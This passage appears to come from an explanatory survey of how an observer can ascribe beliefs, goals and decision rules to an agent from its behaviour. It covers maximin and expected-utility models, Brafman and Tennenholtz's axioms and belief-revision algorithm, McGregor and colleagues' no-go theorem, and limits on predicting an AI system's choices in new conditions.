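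An interpretation can meet both requirements even if the model of the environment is wrong. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. The hidden states need not exist, and the machine never observes the rewards. Sondik's machine would meet the requirements even if its inputs came from coin tosses. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow less error. Their robot can be wrong about where the can is, but the observer computes its perceived outcomes from the real effects of its actions. If the robot's wheels slip and it doesn't account for this, the observer has to find some other explanation for its choices, or treat the slipping as a fact about the world that the robot doesn't know.

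In other ways, Biehl and Virgo's condition is very strict. Updating must be exact, so a machine that rounded its probabilities to two decimal places would fail under this interpretation. The observer must also know the machine's internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption. But the updating requirement does not restrict how the machine responds to an input that the model gives probability zero. This gap is reasonable for an input that never arrives, but an observer could abuse it by declaring impossible any input to which the machine responds incorrectly.

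Later work moves closer to ascription from behaviour alone. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, which are systems that change partly at random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only what an outsider can observe of a system, with no reference to its internal state. This makes it unnecessary to examine the system's internals, but it also gives up the evidence that the internal dynamics gave about how the system's beliefs change.

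### Whole plans or single actions

Testing the agency hypothesis requires comparing whole protocols, which can be a lot of work. An observer might instead check, at each local state, whether the agent could have done better by changing only its action there. Brafman and Tennenholtz call the corresponding property *backwards induction*, because one can construct a protocol that has it by choosing the best final actions first and then working back to the start.

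The two tests can disagree if the observer leaves out local states that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot can collect a parcel worth 5 or open a door. If it opens the door, it can then collect a parcel worth 10 or leave with nothing. The robot always collects the first parcel, but its program would make it leave with nothing if it opened the door. Changing only its first action would reduce the result from 5 to 0, so the robot passes the single-action test at the start. It fails the test that compares whole plans, because opening the door and collecting the second parcel is worth 10. The observer can find the fault with the single-action test only by also applying it behind the door.

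Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, under certain conditions, an observer who can match an agent's whole plans can also match its single actions. The agent must have perfect recall and finitely many local states, its runs must be finite, and its preferences must satisfy the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one action to another given each of two sets of plausible worlds also prefers it given both sets together. The observer can then assign a value to each state (a *local* utility function) such that every action the agent takes has the most preferred immediate outcome.

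This makes the comparison easier but changes what the utilities mean. The value of a position now has to include everything that follows from it, so the can-seeking robot's local utility must reflect how far the robot still has to go. In Sondik's example, action 1 has the lower expected immediate cost at m = 0.15 (−2.8, compared with −2.55 for action 2), but the machine correctly chooses action 2 because of later costs. An observer who compared only immediate costs would record a mismatch.

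### Which local states count

A condition that covers every conceivable local state causes a problem at states the agent never reaches. If no run leads to a local state, no world is compatible with it, so under Fagin and colleagues' definition of knowledge the agent trivially knows everything there, including contradictions. The halting robot would know both that it is inside the region and that it is outside. Fagin and colleagues therefore ignore what a protocol prescribes at local states that never arise when the agent follows it.

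Brafman and Tennenholtz state their condition for every local state, but they also require B(l) to be non-empty and to contain only worlds that the agent can reach by following its own protocol. No set meets both requirements at a local state that the protocol never leads to, so the hypothesis only makes sense for local states that the agent can reach. Biehl and Virgo include every internal state of the machine, which is possible because the interpretation map supplies a belief for each state, even one the machine never enters.

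An observer usually sees only some of the reachable states. If the robot finds the can at A, the observer doesn't learn what it would have chosen after finding A empty. The observer can require the model to match the robot's choices only in the observed states, and treat its predictions for the other states as untested. But even this weaker condition may depend on choices that nobody has seen. For example, what the halting robot knows at one reading can depend on what it would do at another.

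### Ties

In the can example, the path that leans towards A and its mirror image, which leans towards B, are tied for best. If the condition required the agent's choice to be the single best one, no robot with these beliefs and utilities could meet it. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore require only that the agent's protocol be one of the most preferred.

Biehl and Virgo's condition is slightly stricter. When several actions are equally good, the optimal policy can choose any of them, but the choice depends only on the belief, so two internal states with the same belief must produce the same output. A robot that treats A and B as equally likely every day, but leans left on Mondays and right on Tuesdays, could satisfy the agency hypothesis, provided its local state includes the day. To satisfy Biehl and Virgo's condition, it would need different beliefs on the two days.

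For knowledge-based programs, Huang and van der Meyden require the protocol to allow exactly the actions that the program prescribes. If the agent that cannot observe x has a clock, the program allows it to set x to 1 or to 3 at time 0. A protocol that always chose 3 would never do anything the program forbids, but it would not count as an implementation because it leaves out setting x to 1.

If the condition allows any tied action, it can be met trivially. Assigning the same utility to every course of events gives every protocol the same perceived outcome, so the agency hypothesis holds for any agent, whatever it does. Requiring a unique best choice would exclude this model, but it would also exclude reasonable agents, such as the robot that has two equally good paths to the can. The alternative is to allow ties and restrict the utilities on other grounds, as Brafman and Tennenholtz do when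 they take the robot's task as known and ascribe only its beliefs.

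## Testing whether any model can match

Assigning equal utility to everything matches any agent, but only because all actions tie for best. An observer can also match any agent without ties by making utility depend on the local state and assigning 1 to the action the agent takes there and 0 to every other action. The agent's choice is then the only best one at every local state, under both maximin and expected utility, whatever the agent believes. On this model, the halting robot likes halting when its sensor reads 3. No behaviour could count against such a model, which relies on the made-to-fit preferences that Newell rejected.

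Requiring the beliefs to update correctly does not help much. Biehl and Virgo impose this requirement, but an observer can meet it for any machine whose present internal state and input determine its next internal state. The observer ascribes to the machine the belief that the outside world contains an exact copy of its internal state, which responds to inputs in the same way. The observer also ascribes a reward of 1 for the output that the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The ascribed beliefs are then always certain and follow Bayes' rule, and the machine's output is always optimal.

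### Every deterministic system passes

Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo studied this problem in general, describing their framework in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and proving the theorems in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. Their observer knows how a system's outputs depend, perhaps partly at random, on its past inputs and outputs. The observer invents an environment that supplies the system's inputs and may, at any step, register a "success" that the system cannot see. The system matches this environment if no other behaviour has a higher probability of at least one success in it. The environment represents the system's beliefs and its goal together.

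Every system matches some environment, because if success is impossible, all behaviours have success probability zero and are therefore optimal. A stricter requirement is an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic system and for no others.

For a deterministic system, they construct an environment that checks every output. At each step it sends a random input and registers a success with probability 3/4. Once an output differs from the one the system would have given, success becomes permanently impossible. The system eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other behaviour has some chance of deviating before its first success, and therefore of never succeeding. The 3/4 is arbitrary, but it must be less than 1. If the first step guaranteed success, later outputs would not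 matter, and many behaviours would be optimal.

A system that chooses at random cannot be the only optimal one. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for going left and for going right, so at least one of those choices does at least as well as tossing the coin.

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Determinism is the only special feature of agents' behaviour that an observer could test for here. They doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail, but their framework has no way to rank this explanation below a better one.

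Requiring beliefs to be consistent over time doesn't exclude anything here either. If a system is optimal for some environment, then after any exchange of outputs and inputs it remains optimal for a suitably updated environment. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on what the system did and sensed, and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The assumption is reasonable because only the first success counts, so a system that doesn't know whether it has succeeded should act as if it hasn't. The observer can avoid the assumption by choosing an environment in which success happens at most once.

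The results change when the observer compares the system only with others that share its limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver must turn off a motorway at the second of many identical exits but cannot remember passing any. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest when p is 1/2, so tossing a coin at each exit is the only optimal behaviour among drivers without memory. The result about updating also fails, because a driver who has passed the first exit ought to turn off at the next one but still tosses a coin. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limitations may help to explain why some ascriptions are better than others, though they have only begun to study this.

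### Savage's theorem

An agent can fail the test only if the observer has to use the same preferences in many different situations. Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He began with a person's ranking of *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying the umbrella for nothing if it does not. Savage listed conditions under which the person ranks acts as if by expected utility, using probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes. An outcome has the same utility whatever the person knows, so the observer cannot assign a new set of utilities, 1s and 0s, for each local state.

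One of Savage's conditions is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent that prefers option a to option b given each of two non-overlapping sets of states also prefers a to b given their union. Expected utility satisfies this principle because it adds across states. Option a is better given a set of states if its advantages over b in those states, each multiplied by the state's probability, add up to a positive total. The total over the union is the sum of the two sets' totals, so if both are positive, the combined total is too.

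Savage's theorem requires a person to rank every possible act, including ones that nobody could perform, such as getting soaked if the sun shines and staying dry if it rains. Brafman and Tennenholtz call most of these acts "fictitious, unintuitive entities". They prefer to work with actions the agent can take, and to observe what it chooses as its information varies.

### When maximin can match

Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem uses their simpler set-up, in which the agent chooses only once and every non-empty set of environment states is the PW(l) of some local state. The utility u(a, s) depends on the action a and the state s of the environment, but not on the local state. A maximin model matches the agent's protocol P if, at every l,

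P(l) = argmaxₐ min { u(a, s) : s ∈ PW(l) }.

Brafman and Tennenholtz call a protocol *closed under unions* if, whenever the agent takes the same action knowing only that the world is in U and knowing only that it is in W, it also takes that action knowing only that the world is in U or W. A maximin agent must satisfy this condition, because if a's worst result is better than b's on U and also on W, then a's worst result over both sets together is better than b's. The condition goes further than the sure-thing principle because U and W may overlap.

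For an agent with two actions, closure under unions is enough to guarantee that a maximin model can match its choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this by constructing the utilities. An action is a mistake in a state if the agent would reject it on knowing that state. Each state therefore has one mistake, and a maximin agent acts to avoid the worst mistake that its information leaves possible, so its choices show which mistakes are worse. If it takes a in state s, b in state t, and a when it knows only that the state is s or t, then taking b in s must be worse than taking a in t.

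The construction gives the right action in each state the same top value, equal to the number of states. It then gives 0 to the worst mistakes, meaning those that no other mistake is worse than. It sets those states aside, gives 1 to the worst mistakes that remain, and continues until every mistake has a value.

This could go wrong only if the comparisons formed a cycle, which closure under unions rules out. Suppose the agent prefers a in states 1 and 3 and b in states 2 and 4, and that a mistake is worse in state 1 than in 2, in 2 than in 3, in 3 than in 4, and in 4 than in 1. The agent then takes a given {1, 2} and given {3, 4}, so it must take a given all four states. But it also takes b given {2, 3} and given {4, 1}, so it must take b given all four, a contradiction. The same argument works for longer cycles.

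### The sweater policy

Brafman and Tennenholtz's example is a rule, which they call a policy, for when an agent wears a sweater. The weather may be cold, OK or hot. The agent wears the sweater if it knows that the weather is cold, or knows only that it is cold or OK. It goes without the sweater in the other five information states.

The choice at "cold or OK" means that going without a sweater in the cold is worse than wearing one in OK weather. The choice at "cold or hot" means that wearing one in the heat is worse still. The construction therefore gives these utilities:

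| | Cold | OK | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Go without | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Maximin then reproduces all seven choices:

| What the agent knows | Worst result of wearing it | Worst result of going without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3 | 1 | Wear |
| OK | 2 | 3 | Go without |
| Hot | 0 | 3 | Go without |
| Cold or OK | 2 | 1 | Wear |
| Cold or hot | 0 | 1 | Go without |
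| OK or hot | 0 | 3 | Go without |
| Cold, OK or hot | 0 | 1 | Go without |

In this model, the agent most wants to avoid overheating, then shivering, then being slightly too warm, which is plausible. But the construction gives every right action the top value, so the three 3s are not evidence that the agent is equally comfortable in all three kinds of weather when suitably dressed.

### A choice that maximin cannot match

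Another of Brafman and Tennenholtz's examples is Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other chocolate. Alex finds an unmarked bar. He would eat it if he knew that it was Swiss or American, or if he knew that it was Swiss or French. If his protocol is closed under unions, he would also eat it knowing only that it came from one of the three countries. By the same reasoning, if he would eat it for every pair of possible countries that includes Switzerland, he would eat it for any longer list that includes Switzerland.

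Now suppose that Alex maximises expected utility and considers the three countries equally likely. Compared with leaving the bar, eating it is better by 1.5 if it is Swiss and worse by 1 if it is American or French. If it could only be American or Swiss, eating it is better by 0.25 on average, so he eats it. The same holds if it could only be Swiss or French. But if it could come from any of the three, eating it is worse by about 0.17 on average, so he leaves it.

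No maximin model matches these choices, whatever the utilities. Alex eats the bar when it is American or Swiss, so missing a Swiss bar must be worse than eating an American one. By the same argument, it must be worse than eating a French one. Missing a Swiss bar is therefore the worst of the three mistakes, so a maximin agent would eat the bar to avoid it.

The two pairs overlap, so Alex does not violate the sure-thing principle. Both include Switzerland, so adding their totals counts the gain of 1.5 twice, although Alex can get it only once. Brafman and Tennenholtz trace the difference to a property called *column duplication*. A criterion has this property if its choice never changes when we add a state in which every action has the same result as in an existing state. Maximin has it, because a second disliked country doesn't change the worst case, but expected utility with equal probabilities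 does not, because each extra country makes it less likely that the bar is Swiss.

Whether column duplication is reasonable depends partly on how the world is described. If the modeller splits "French" into "French with nuts" and "French without nuts" for no particular reason, it would be odd for Alex's choice to change. It could change, though, if every state on the new list had equal probability. Ignoring the number of states looks much less sensible if the extra ones are real alternatives.

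Some criteria fail even when the sets do not overlap. The Hurwicz criterion scores an action by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Suppose the two weights are equal, and action a yields 0, 10, 6 and 6 in four states while action b yields 4, 5, 4 and 7. Action a scores higher given the first two states (5 against 4.5) and given the last two (6 against 5.5), but b scores higher given all four (5.5 against 5).

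### Three or more actions

With more than two actions, Brafman and Tennenholtz start from the agent's complete ranking of the actions at each local state, which shows what the agent would do if its first choice became unavailable. Closure under unions must now hold for every pair of actions, but it is no longer enough. The rankings must also be *closed under chains*, which prevents the comparisons between mistakes from forming a cycle.

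The basic comparison is the same as before. Suppose the agent ranks a′ above a in state s, a above a′ in state s′, and a′ above a when it knows only that the state is s or s′. Then, under maximin, a must have a lower utility in s than a′ has in s′. Within a single state, the ranking itself shows which action has the lower utility. Such comparisons can link a series of action-state pairs into a chain. Closure under chains requires that if the agent's choices also allow a direct comparison of the first pair with the last, that comparison agrees with the chain. Maximin agents meet this condition because the comparisons reflect the order of their utilities, which is transitive.

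A variation on Brafman and Tennenholtz's example shows why the condition is needed. Someone can ski, jog or walk, and the weather may be snowy, rainy or warm.

| What the person knows | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Snow | Ski, jog, walk |
| Rain | Jog, walk, ski |
| Warm | Ski, walk, jog |
| Snow or rain | Jog, walk, ski |
| Rain or warm | Ski, jog, walk |
| Snow or warm | Ski, jog, walk |
| Snow, rain or warm | Ski, jog, walk |

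These rankings are closed under unions for every pair of actions, but no utilities can produce them. Walking ranks above skiing given snow or rain, so skiing in the rain must be worse than walking in the snow. Skiing ranks above jogging given rain or warm weather, so jogging in warm weather must be worse than skiing in the rain. Jogging ranks above walking given snow or warm weather, so walking in the snow must be worse than jogging in warm weather, which contradicts the first two requirements.

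An observer who saw only the person's first choices would not notice the problem. When all three activities are available, the person always skis or jogs, never walks, and those choices are closed under unions, so a maximin model fits them. The model does not fit what the person would do if one of the activities were unavailable.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that closure under unions and closure under chains are together sufficient for any finite number of actions, and extend the theorem to agents that are indifferent between some actions. The model must then reproduce the indifference exactly, so giving everything equal utility would match only an agent that was indifferent between all its actions at every local state. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) shows that the same two conditions also determine whether some other criteria can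 match.

### What the test rules out

With two actions and three states, there are seven information states and so 2⁷ = 128 possible protocols. Only 26 of them are closed under unions. If the observer is free to choose both the probabilities and the utilities, expected utility can match 32 protocols: the same 26 and six that resemble Alex's. Maximin can match 150 of 32,768 protocols with four states, and 1,082 of about 2.1 billion with five, or about one in two million. An arbitrary table of choices would therefore almost certainly fail. However, an agent that always does the same thing, such as a stone, passes whatever the number of states.

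The test excludes so much because a maximin model is short. For the robot with 20 possible places for the can, 40 utilities replaced a table of over a million rows. In general, a model with n states and m actions needs nm utilities, which Brafman and Tennenholtz show can be stored in space on the order of nm log(nm). Most large tables of choices have no description that short. They acknowledge that even the short version is often too long. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no features, for example, has more than a billion states, and each action needs a utility in every one.

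In these theorems, the agent takes every possible world into account. Adding a belief assignment B(l) could weaken the test considerably. If the observer could choose B(l) separately at each local state, a maximin model with two actions and three states could match 50 of the 128 protocols. Alex's protocol would be among them, because the observer could say that Alex believes the bar is American whenever it might come from any of the three countries.

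Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid this by using a single ranking of the states by plausibility, with B(l) containing the most plausible states in PW(l). They show that the ranking does not let maximin match any more protocols. The observer can get the same choices without it by raising the utility of every action in the less plausible states, so that these states never determine an action's worst result while a more plausible state is possible. If the utilities are already fixed, the ranking does allow more matches.

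Brafman and Tennenholtz also asked when a model exists in their fuller framework, where the observer ascribes beliefs and a decision criterion as well as preferences. They characterised a class of agents that can be modelled this way, and called these agents "goal-seeking".

### Which choices the observer needs to see

To confirm a match, the observer must know what the agent does in every information state. If there are three or more actions, the observer must also know how the agent ranks all of them in each state. McGregor and colleagues similarly assume that the observer knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. This is realistic for a program that the observer can run from any local state, but much less so for an animal.

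Far fewer observations can be enough to show that no model matches. Suppose Alex eats a bar that might be Swiss or American and one that might be Belgian or French, but leaves one that might be Swiss or Belgian and one that might be American or French. Leaving a bar that might come from any of the four countries would contradict the first two choices, and eating it would contradict the other two. The two bars in each pair have no possible country in common, so these four choices rule out expected utility as well as maximin.

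No number of choices can test a model if each state of the environment always gives the agent the same information. No two local states then share a possible state, so the observer can again match every protocol by assigning utility 1 to the action the agent takes in each state and 0 to the rest. These utilities depend only on the action and the environment, as the theorem requires, because the environment determines the local state. This applies to a heating controller with an exact thermometer if it chooses only once and on temperature alone. To test a maximin model of the controller, the observer would have to see what it does at the same temperatures with less information, for instance with a thermometer that shows only whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees.

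## Inferring beliefs when the goals are given

An observer who already knows what an agent wants only has to infer the agent's beliefs. Designers usually know what their machine is for, and an experimenter who rewards an animal with food can often assume that the animal wants it. The observer holds the agent's protocol, utilities and decision criterion fixed and looks for a belief assignment under which every choice is one of the best available. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's constraint satisfaction problem, this leaves only the sets B(l) unknown, and each choice rules out some candidates for them.

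### What one choice reveals

Suppose a commuter can take the bus (action a) or cycle (action b), and the day will be dry (state s) or wet (state t). The utilities are:

| | Dry (s) | Wet (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus (a) | 2 | 3 |
| Cycle (b) | 4 | 1 |

The commuter uses maximin and does not know what the weather will be, so there are three possible beliefs. If only dry weather is plausible, cycling is better (4 against 2). If only wet weather is plausible, the bus is better (3 against 1). If both are plausible, the bus is again better, because its worst result is 2 and cycling's is 1. A commuter who cycles must therefore consider wet weather implausible. A commuter who takes the bus may consider only wet weather plausible, or both wet and dry.

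The inferred beliefs depend heavily on the decision rule. Under expected utility, cycling is at least as good as taking the bus whenever the probability of dry weather is at least 1/2. The same bicycle ride then shows only that the commuter thinks the probability of rain is at most 1/2.

Some behaviour fits no belief. Suppose the commuter can also stay at home, which is worth 0 on a dry day and 5 on a wet one, and ranks the bus last when the weather is unknown. Under maximin, preferring cycling to the bus means ignoring rain, and preferring staying at home to the bus means ignoring dry weather, but no non-empty belief ignores both. Expected utility fails too, because preferring cycling to the bus requires a probability of dry weather above 1/2, and preferring staying at home to the bus requires one below 1/2. The observer may have assumed the wrong criterion. A commuter who looked only at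 the best result of each option would rank staying at home first, cycling second and the bus last.

### The BEL axioms

A single plausibility order again connects the beliefs at different local states, but here it may leave some pairs of states unranked. B(l) then contains each state in PW(l) unless PW(l) also contains a more plausible one. In 1997 Brafman and Tennenholtz gave two axioms, called BEL, to test whether such an order can explain a maximin agent's choices when the utilities are given. The axioms apply to an agent that chooses once, and they use its complete ranking of the actions at each local state. An earlier theorem of theirs covered only utilities of 0 and 1.

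The axioms rest on comparisons like the one the cyclist reveals. Suppose an agent knows only that the state is s or t, and prefers b to a even though

U(b, t) < min{U(a, s), U(a, t)} and U(a, s) < U(b, s).

The first inequality means that a maximin agent that considered both states would prefer a. The second means that b is better if the agent ignores t. The agent therefore treats s as more plausible than t. The cyclist's numbers satisfy both inequalities, since 1 is less than 2 and 3, and 2 is less than 4.

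The first axiom requires that these comparisons never form a cycle. The commuter who ranks the bus last violates it by treating each of the two states as more plausible than the other.

For the second axiom, let M(l) be the set of states in PW(l) for which the agent reveals no more plausible alternative in PW(l). Suppose the agent prefers action x to action y at l, and s is a state in M(l) where y has its worst result in that set. Then, for every t in M(l), the agent must also prefer x to y when it knows only that the state is s or t. Since t can be s itself, the agent must prefer x to y when it knows that the state is s.

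To see why the axioms are sufficient, suppose they hold but the agent prefers x at l while maximin over M(l) favours y. Then x has a result in some state t of M(l) that is worse than any result of y in M(l). By the second axiom, there is some state s such that the agent prefers x both when it knows that the state is s and when it knows only that the state is s or t. So x is better in s, and the agent treats s as more plausible than t. But then t cannot be in M(l), which is a contradiction. This argument holds only if the utilities match the agent's choices when it knows the state exactly. The observer must check this separately because BEL does not cover it.

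Brafman and Tennenholtz also state that the axioms are necessary. This is true if the order is a ranking, which sorts all the states into levels, but it can fail if some states are not comparable. Suppose x yields 5, 6 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, while y yields 3, 7 and 2. The agent treats state 2 as more plausible than state 3 and makes no other comparison. If all three states are possible, it ignores state 3 and prefers x. If only states 2 and 3 are possible, it prefers y. It would also prefer y if it ignored neither state, so this choice does not reveal the comparison. M(l) then contains all three states, y has its worst result in state 3, and the second axiom requires the agent to prefer x given states 1 and 3. But the agent prefers y, because y's worst result in those states is 2 and x's is 1. BEL would therefore reject this agent even though a plausibility order explains all its choices.

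The axioms assume that no two utilities are equal, which excludes another way to detect beliefs. If two actions both yield 0 in s, but the first yields 2 in t and the second yields 1, they tie under plain maximin. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an agent that prefers the first action must be treating t as more plausible than s.

Perny (2013) places their work among approaches that compare acts only by their consequences in the most plausible states. These approaches do not need a common scale for preferences and uncertainty, but they cannot represent a trade-off between the two. If cycling in the rain were worth −1,000 instead of 1, a commuter who considered rain implausible would still cycle. An expected-utility maximiser who gave rain a 10% chance would switch from cycling to taking the bus.

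### Beliefs that change over time

An agent that acts several times also learns between actions. Suppose the commuter hears a forecast in the morning, then decides how to travel and, if it rains on the way, whether to ride on or shelter. The forecast may be wrong, so there are five possible worlds the evening before:

| World | Forecast | Weather | Bus | Cycle, ride on in rain | Cycle, shelter from rain |
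|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Dry | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Good | Shower | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Good | Rain all day | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Storm warning | Dry | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Storm warning | Storm | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Brafman and Tennenholtz call a belief assignment *admissible* if the agent keeps every plausible world that its new information allows. Suppose the agent is at local state l, acts, and arrives at l′. Let N(B(l)) be the worlds that result from those in B(l) when the agent takes its action. If at least one of them is in PW(l′), then

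B(l′) = N(B(l)) ∩ PW(l′).

If no world in PW(l′) was plausible in the previous state, l′ is a *revision state*, and B(l′) can be any non-empty subset of PW(l′). For example, if the commuter considers worlds 1 and 3 plausible in the evening, both remain plausible after a good forecast, but only world 3 remains plausible once it starts to rain. If only world 1 was plausible, the rain leads to a revision state. Admissible change resembles conditioning a probability on new evidence, which is undefined when the evidence had probability zero.

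For an agent with perfect recall, a belief assignment is admissible exactly when it comes from a ranking of the possible initial worlds. At each local state l, the agent considers plausible the worlds in PW(l) that began in the best-ranked initial worlds still possible. New information can rule out worlds from the top rank, but worlds from the next rank become plausible only when none from the top rank is left, which happens at a revision state. Without perfect recall, an agent could reach the same local state by two routes that left different worlds plausible, but a belief assignment allows only one set of plausible worlds at each local state.

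### Why admissibility costs little

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1995) say in *Towards Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* that using this kind of belief change requires only weak modelling assumptions. Their main argument is a theorem that if an observer can ascribe beliefs that match the agent's protocol at its initial state and at every later revision state, then the observer can ascribe an admissible assignment that matches it at all local states. They also prove that for an agent with admissible beliefs, a protocol built by backwards induction is one of the best at the start. An agent that follows such a protocol therefore acts as if its beliefs were admissible, even if they are not.

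For example, suppose the commuter cycles after a good forecast and rides on if it rains, but takes the bus after a storm warning. An observer can match these choices with an admissible belief by saying that the commuter never took worlds 2 and 3 seriously. The choices also fit a commuter who took all five worlds seriously in the evening and dismissed the possibility of rain on hearing the good forecast, but that change is not admissible, because a good forecast does not exclude rain.

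The theorems assume finitely many local states, finite runs, perfect recall and the sure-thing principle. The last assumption is open to question because, as Brafman and Tennenholtz later noted, the principle is no longer essential when an agent chooses between plans during which its information can change.

Under maximin, ties can make one of the theorems fail. According to the theorem, if a protocol is among the best at the start, an agent with admissible beliefs will still rank it among the best at every later state. Suppose the commuter considers all five worlds plausible. In the evening, the commuter's plan ties with always taking the bus, because a storm would reduce the result of either plan to 0. A good forecast rules out the storm, and the bus then has the better worst case (2 against 1). The theorem holds if the original plan was the only best one, or if the criterion is expected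 utility with a positive probability for every plausible world.

### Finding the most general belief assignment

Several admissible assignments may match the same protocol. Brafman and Tennenholtz give an algorithm that finds the *most general belief assignment*, the one that requires the fewest assumptions. This assignment ranks every world as high as the agent's choices permit, so an observer who uses it ascribes to the agent no more confidence than its behaviour requires.

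The algorithm uses a subroutine to find the largest set of worlds that matches the agent's choice at a single local state. For maximin, the observer can find this set only by deleting worlds. If another plan has a better worst case than the agent's plan, the observer deletes every world in which the agent's plan yields less than the other plan's worst case, then checks again. No matching belief could contain a deleted world, because removing worlds cannot lower the other plan's worst case.

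The full procedure is as follows:

1. Let b be the set of all worlds possible at the agent's initial local state.
2. If b is empty, stop, because no admissible assignment exists.
3. Reduce b to its largest subset that matches the agent's protocol at the initial state.
4. Work out which local states the agent can reach from the worlds in b, and at each of them let B(l) be the worlds in PW(l) that come from b.
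5. If the agent's choice at some l does not match B(l), find the largest subset of B(l) that it does match. Remove the rest of B(l) from b and return to step 2.
6. If all the choices match, keep these beliefs and set aside the local states they cover. Any local states left over begin at revision states, so repeat the procedure from each of those.

For the commuter, b starts with all five worlds. Step 3 removes none of them, because no plan has a worst case better than 0. In step 4, worlds 1, 2 and 3 are plausible after a good forecast. The bus guarantees 2, so cycling doesn't match this belief, and step 5 removes worlds 2 and 3. On the second pass, the commuter's choices match worlds 1, 4 and 5 everywhere.

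In the one remaining local state, the commuter is cycling and it has started to rain. Worlds 2 and 3 are possible there. Riding on yields 1 in both, while sheltering could yield 0, so the choice to ride on matches the belief that both worlds are plausible. This gives a ranking with worlds 1, 4 and 5 first and worlds 2 and 3 second. Under this ranking, the commuter considers rain implausible after a good forecast but considers a storm plausible after a warning.

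Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the algorithm takes time O(i²·m·c), where i is the number of possible initial worlds, m is the number of local states that can arise while the agent follows its protocol, and c is the time the subroutine takes at one local state. One pass through the local states takes at most about m·c. Every failed pass removes at least one initial world, so there are at most i passes from each starting point, and there are at most i revision states to start from. For the commuter, i and m are both 5, so the bound allows 125 uses of the subroutine, but ten are enough. With 20 initial worlds, i² is 400, while the initial state alone has over a million candidate beliefs. The time c can still be large if the subroutine has to compare whole plans.

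The algorithm also requires a single largest matching set. Maximin guarantees one because its choices are closed under unions, but the principle of indifference does not. Suppose someone shares Alex's taste in chocolate, gaining 1.5 from eating a Swiss bar and losing 1 from eating any other, and eats a bar that may be Swiss, American or French. The choice matches the belief that the bar is Swiss or American, and the belief that it is Swiss or French, but not the belief that it could be any of the three. No single matching belief is the most general, so the observer would have to choose between these two on other grounds.

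### Predicting the next action

Before predicting the agent's next action, the observer must revise the ascribed beliefs, and admissibility supplies the rule for doing so. If the commuter sets off by bicycle after a good forecast, the commuter can consider only world 1 plausible. If the road is still dry, the rule leaves this belief unchanged, and the observer predicts that the commuter will keep cycling.

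The rule gives no answer at revision states, where something has happened that the agent did not expect, so predictions are weakest there. When it starts to rain, the commuter's earlier beliefs have all turned out to be wrong, and the decision to cycle does not show what will replace them. Sheltering is better (1.5 against 1) if the commuter now thinks the rain is only a shower, but riding on is better if all-day rain is plausible. Admissibility permits either belief, so the observer cannot predict the choice without further evidence, such as what the commuter did the last time it rained.

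Revision also assumes that the agent is logically omniscient. *Belief ascription under bounded resources* shows that correct ascription cannot be guaranteed, even in the limit, for agents that reason about one another's beliefs with limited memory and computing power.

A mistake about the agent's goal can be harder to notice, because the observer may explain the agent's choice by ascribing a belief the agent doesn't hold. Suppose the commuter enjoys cycling so much that a wet ride is worth 2.5 instead of 1. Cycling is then best under maximin even if the commuter considers rain plausible, since the worst result of taking the bus is 2. An observer who uses the original utilities would conclude that the commuter considers rain implausible. The observer might discover the error only when the commuter does something else that shows rain seems plausible to them, such as packing a raincoat.

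One alternative is to estimate the goal and the beliefs together. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu and Schrater (2018) model an agent as solving a partially observable decision problem, possibly with wrong assumptions about the task. They search for the task parameters and rewards that make the agent's observed actions most likely. In simulations of a foraging task used in neuroscience, their method recovered the internal models and reward functions of suboptimal agents. Because the agents were simulated, the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an animal whose goals lie outside the range the observer considered.

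### When circumstances change

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows an AI system's utility and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its present environment. The observer also sees those effects, but doesn't see the causal model that the system uses to predict what would happen in other environments.

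One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise an average outcome between 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have the healthier level. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. If every patient also took a drug that fixed blood pressure at the healthier level, the data would not show how the other 60% would respond. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0.

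Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't exclude either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match all the existing data. In one, the success rates under the new drug are 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In the other, they are 0.4 and 0.8, so it would choose treatment 0. When the AI has no further information about the patient, as here, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible average is below the lowest possible average of some other decision. This is easier when the new condition was already common, because the ranges are narrower. If 90% of patients already had the healthier blood pressure, each range would be only 0.1 wide.

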